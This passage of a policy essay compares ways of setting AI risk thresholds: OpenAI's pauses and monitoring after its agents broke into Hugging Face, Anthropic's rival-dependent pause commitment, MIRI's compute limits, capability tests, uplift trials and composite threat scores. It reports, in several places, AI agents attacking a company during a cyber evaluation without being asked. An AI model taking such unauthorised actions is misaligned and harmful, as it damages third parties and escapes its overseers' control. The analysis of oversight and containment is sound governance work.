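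OpenAI responded on 7 August by pausing internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 18 August it had isolated workloads from networks and introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the monitoring's compute overhead at about 20%. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

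The pauses gave OpenAI time that its early-warning tests hadn't provided. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with affected workloads until they met the new requirements, however long that took. An open-ended pause is safer than a fixed lead time if nobody knows how long the safeguards will take.

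OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the test evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face as reasons for the response. OpenAI had already paused some work after that attack, so part of its preparation followed a real failure of containment.

OpenAI had also left important preparation until late. Its 2025 framework didn't specify the safeguards a Critical model would need, but required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it was still rewriting the document, and it doesn't appear to have published a new version before declaring Astra Critical or in the following three months. OpenAI did describe safeguards for Astra alongside the declaration, but outsiders had no Critical standard published in advance to judge them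 against.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and holds models back when it needs more time, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. These checkpoints make it less important to predict when a model will cross a threshold, provided that the reviewers can stop a model.

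### When a pause depends on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's commitment to delay has depended partly on what rivals are doing, to account for the disadvantage of stopping while competitors carry on.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the research-automation threshold. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

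This makes the company's lead over its rivals an input to a safety decision. Gan's catch-up formula gives an idea of how long such a delay could last. Suppose Anthropic stops when it is six points ahead, a raw lead of six months, and no longer considers its lead significant once it shrinks to two points. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from copying would take 5.7 months to narrow the gap to two points. One that relies entirely on its own research would take four months. If the safeguards needed eight months, the commitment to delay would in either case expire before they were ready.

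The policy doesn't define "significant" or "soon", and uncertainty about rivals weakens the commitment. If Anthropic doesn't know how close its rivals are, it lacks the clear evidence that would oblige it to delay. Two companies with dangerous models could each suspect the other of being close, and both continue. By contrast, a treaty planner who doesn't know how fast a violator could move would probably assume a short lead time and set a stricter limit.

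A second commitment covers some of these cases. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it can. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

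Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports, as a further reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for any system in which developers judge their own models. A weaker commitment may make their reports more honest, but it also makes those reports less consequential. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

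OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. This clause applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's lead condition also requires a forecast of what rivals will soon be able to do.

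Companies have paused without waiting for these conditions to apply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

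Shared thresholds would make it less risky for one company to stop, and OpenAI now proposes them. It wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' progress on this measure. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't check, so a competitor couldn't use them to work out how far ahead or behind it was.

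## Which other indicators could set or trigger a threshold?

Governments could base a threshold on the computing power used in training, tests of a model's abilities, trials of how much a model helps a particular attacker, or a score that takes hostile intent into account. Each is in some way easier to observe than lead time, but none shows how long other governments would have to respond. A limit on training compute can apply before a dangerous model exists. Tests and trials measure real abilities, but only once somebody has trained the model.

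### Limits on training compute

The draft treaty from MIRI counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out during training. It sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it in advance, including the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

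Smaller runs need no permission. Older models have a separate limit because companies had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are public, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can stop large modifications.

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and by the time testing shows this, it may be too late to contain the model. Inspectors can, however, count compute in advance. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch even very small clusters of chips.

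MIRI explains in a separate post that the numbers are guesses, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. MIRI chose 10^24 because it is slightly below what developers used for strong models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, and those models did not seem dangerous in the relevant sense. A run of that size would cost about a million dollars. The 10^22 limit is about what 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a week. Few individuals own that many, so hobbyists wouldn't cross the limit by accident.

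These limits are far stricter than existing law. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 sets its at 10^26, and that those laws impose duties on developers where MIRI would impose a ban.

A compute limit applies equally to a hospital and an army, whatever their intentions. But MIRI's draft treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove a violator's purpose, but a company that miscounted the compute for a translation model would initially face the same suspicion as a secret weapons laboratory. The draft lets the treaty's technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

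The limit gives little indication of speed unless it is combined with a limit on chips. MIRI would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and calculates that these would need 730 days to carry out 10^24 operations if they ran at their full rated speed. At that speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 12 days and one of 10,000 would need 28 hours, so almost all of the warning time comes from finding the chips.

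Finding hidden sites is also likely to be the first part of enforcement to fail. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect inspectors to keep control of declared data centres and newly made chips as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, but conclude that hidden sites would become too hard to find. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

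Many AI chips are already unaccounted for. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located only 15% of the chips in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could do better than Epoch AI, but MIRI concedes that they probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

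MIRI also acknowledges the concern that its plan leaves breakout time too short, because a country that decided to cheat would already have the chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. MIRI prefers to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to stop violators.

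### How better algorithms wear the limit down

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. This table applies the lowest and highest estimated rates of improvement, 3-fold and 60-fold a year, to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
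| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because nobody needs permission for a run below 10^22 FLOP. At the fastest rate, a developer could reproduce a forbidden model without any oversight in little more than a year.

MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal, so some of this erosion would happen before the limits applied. To slow it after that, the draft bans research into better training methods and allows monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. The head of the technical body can also lower the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. But the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so a country that benefited from the higher limit could wait for it to return.

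A developer can also improve a model without a large training run. Letting the model work longer on each problem adds no training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes any duty on inference (running a trained model). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 1% is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for a fine-tuning run of that size but would not ban it.

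Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The criticism is fair for a threshold that lawmakers set and never revise. It is weaker against a limit that inspectors revise often, but even that limit eventually stops working. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

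### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test measures the dangerous ability directly, which avoids the guesswork about compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates time horizons for hacking from a set of self-contained exercises, using an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

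These tests need no assumption about intent because they measure what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack. They therefore give the same score to a model kept inside a company and one that anybody can download.

A single test also requires no assumption about speed, but using tests for early warning does. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. If a rule required a company to stop at 12 hours, and the company's best model was at one hour, the earlier trend would give 29 months' warning and the later one 17. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

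The ability can also improve sharply without a new product. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and was the first to complete a second simulated network. A rule that required tests only at product launches could miss such a change.

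Some of the apparent improvement on the 32-step network could be luck, though, because ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten.

The tests can err in either direction. They probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do, because AISI limits each exercise to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens in the network attacks, and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. But the simulated networks are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company.

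The exercises are also becoming too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the cap. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. If a treaty set its threshold at 40 hours, these exercises couldn't show whether a model had crossed it.

An 80% success rate may also be the wrong standard for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Failed attempts could alert the victim, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that requires reliable success could still be triggered too late.

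Testing for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Regulators who require more of these tests therefore also need to require secure places to run them.

### What stands between an actor and a harm

A test score doesn't show who could do what with a model. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, approaches this question in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) by picturing a ladder with a gate at the top. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the money, skills, materials and access the actor needs to reach it. AI can supply some of the rungs the actor lacks.

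The threshold is set by how hard the harm is to carry out, not by how severe it would be. A state laboratory already has most of what it needs to cause the harm, while a lone novice has very little. A model that explains uranium enrichment helps both of them, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or uranium.

Musheno suggests that evaluators record six things:

- the harm and the threshold for it
- the actor and what that actor already has
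- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or necessary expertise
- the human help and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders.

Biology shows why the choice of actor matters. In work published in August 2026, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The models could help an expert laboratory a great deal, but a novice who downloaded them would still lack almost everything else the project needed.

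The choice of actors builds an assumption about intent into the method. An analyst who examines what a terrorist group could do has already assumed that the group wants to do it, and nobody examines the actors who seem harmless. This assumption is more targeted than the one behind breakout time, but it could be awkward in a treaty because the "named actor" might be one of the governments negotiating it.

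Ladders and gates have no unit of time, so they don't give a lead time unless somebody estimates how long each remaining step would take. Suppose a criminal group wants to shut down a power company. It needs three months to get into the company's network, six to write the attack software and nine to learn how the control equipment works. That takes 18 months if the group does one thing at a time and nine if it does everything at once. A model that writes the software in a day saves almost six months in the first case and nothing in the second. An evaluator who reported only that AI had "removed an obstacle" would miss this difference. The difference also matters for a country that builds bomb components while it enriches uranium.

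The main danger is that analysts overlook an actor or a route. Four kinds of actor and three kinds of harm already make 12 combinations, and each needs its own experts. Musheno notes that in some fields an autonomous model can climb most of the ladder by itself. An evaluator who considered only human attackers would have missed the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody had asked the agents to attack the company.

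### Trials of how much a model helps

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

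The participants worked alone for up to eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Participants got objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from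 6.6%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances.

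Given that range, two sensible rules could lead to opposite decisions because one requires proof of danger and the other requires proof of safety. Suppose a government considers a twofold increase dangerous. This trial wouldn't lead to a restriction if the rule is to restrict a model once a trial has shown a twofold increase, but the model would be restricted if the rule is to restrict it until a trial has ruled out that increase.

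Studies that test people only at a computer find much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Carrying out an experiment takes different skills from planning one. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. A threshold based on written work would therefore trigger much sooner than one based on laboratory work.

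But people may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture to the model. However, participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

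The trial assumes that somebody is trying, since the participants were paid volunteers with a set task, so it doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy materials, which the organisers supplied. It could be easier in others, because the attacker could take longer than eight weeks or recruit an expert.

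A bigger problem is that such trials are slow. The last session took place in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. They warn that these results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", partly because biology-specific models and people's skill with AI have advanced. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. A company that had to wait for such a trial before each release might hold every model back for most of a year, but if it released the model first, the results would describe one that people had already been using for months.

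### A score that includes intent

Unlike breakout time, a composite score can take hostility into account. The Institute for Science and International Security adds up points for Iran's behaviour, statements and nuclear programme. *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2025) gave Iran 157 points out of 180 in what appears to be its latest edition, from April 2025. Any total above 150 counts as "Extreme Danger".

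Each of the six parts is worth up to 30 points. The figures for February 2024 follow from the total and the changes that Albright and colleagues report.

| Part of the score | February 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | 28 | 20 |
| Hostile rhetoric | 29 | 29 |
| Lack of transparency | 21 | 24 |
| Nuclear breakout | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitive nuclear capabilities | 22 | 27 |
| Work on the weapon itself | 21 | 27 |
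| Total | 151 | 157 |

Albright and colleagues don't explain why the six parts should count equally, and the choice affects the result. If hostile actions counted double, the total would have fallen from 179 to 177 out of 210, suggesting that Iran had become slightly less dangerous.

The points for hostile actions also don't measure intent very well. They fell by eight because Israel had weakened Iran's allies and air defences, not because Iran had become friendlier. Brewer argues that these losses made the nuclear option more important to Iran. Albright and colleagues agree that the conflict made a decision to build a bomb more likely, but the conflict lowered this part of the score.

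Another weakness is that the breakout part of the score has been at its maximum since 2022. The institute treats 60% enriched uranium as usable in a bomb, so it considers Iran's breakout time to have reached zero that year. Iran's stock of that uranium roughly doubled between November 2023 and February 2025, but the breakout part couldn't rise any further. Albright and colleagues counted the growth under sensitive capabilities instead, which also includes how much weapons-grade uranium Iran could make in a breakout, so the score counts some of the same capability twice.

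Adding the scores together can also hide what kind of danger a country poses. A friendly, open country with Iran's nuclear capabilities would score 84. A hostile, secretive country with Iran's other scores but no nuclear programme would score 73. Both totals fall in the institute's "Moderate Danger" band, although the first country might be able to build a bomb in months and the second might need many years.

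The score is published too rarely to serve as a trigger. A government can't rely on a yearly score to detect a breakout that takes a week. The Institute for Science and International Security published editions in May 2023 and February 2024, and the next came 14 months later, two months before Israel attacked Iran.

An AI version would have the same problem with weights. Its designers would have to decide how many points a threatening speech is worth compared with 10,000 undeclared chips, and every government would prefer weights that made its rivals look worse.

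### How the indicators compare with lead time

| Indicator | What analysts observe | What it assumes about intent | What it assumes about speed | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Starting level, chips, staff and route | The actor has decided to go | A forecast of research progress is roughly right | Research goes faster than forecast, or the actor has hidden chips |
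| Training-compute limit | Compute used in each run, and who owns the chips | Nothing, though MIRI's draft presumes the worst of violators | Better algorithms won't quickly make small runs dangerous | Algorithms improve, or inspectors miss a hidden cluster |
| Capability test | A model's success at set tasks | Nothing | Nothing for one test; a steady trend if used as a warning | The tasks are too easy or unrealistic, or the result comes too late |
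| Ladders and gates | What a named actor still lacks | The named actor wants the harm | Nothing, until somebody estimates the time for each step | Analysts overlook an actor or a route |
| Uplift trial | People's success with and without AI | Somebody is trying | The result still holds for newer models | Too few people succeed, or the models are out of date |
| Composite threat score | Behaviour, statements, openness and capabilities | Words and actions reveal intent | Yearly updates are frequent enough | The weights are arbitrary, and one part can hide another |

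Compute limits and capability tests make the strongest pair. The limit stops large runs before they produce a dangerous model, and tests of smaller models show when the limit has become too generous. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can do what took 10^24 a year earlier, the limit is effectively ten times looser and overseers should lower it. MIRI's draft already combines the two measures by providing for evaluations of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute as a way to pick out the models that need closer attention. Neither measure helps much when overseers don't know that a cluster exists.

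Lead time and compute limits also work well together, because inspectors can count chips and lead time gives negotiators a reason for the number they allow. The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 243 days. Restoring the two years would mean cutting the allowance to about five chips. The calculation also shows how soon the rule would affect small businesses and university departments.

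Ladders and gates can make uplift trials faster and cheaper by showing which obstacle to test. In the laboratory trial, people struggled to assemble DNA partly because the AI models often gave them the wrong sequences. When a new model gets those sequences right, researchers could repeat just that task with new volunteers instead of rerunning the whole eight-week trial. A trial can also check whether the model really supplies the rung an analyst has credited it with.

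Inspectors can use a measure of intent to decide where to look first, which they can't do with lead time. But the Iran score already includes breakout time, so a government that used the score alongside lead time would count breakout time twice. It would do better to consider lead time alongside the separate evidence on behaviour and statements, and to use that evidence to decide where inspectors go, without relaxing the limit for countries that currently seem friendly.
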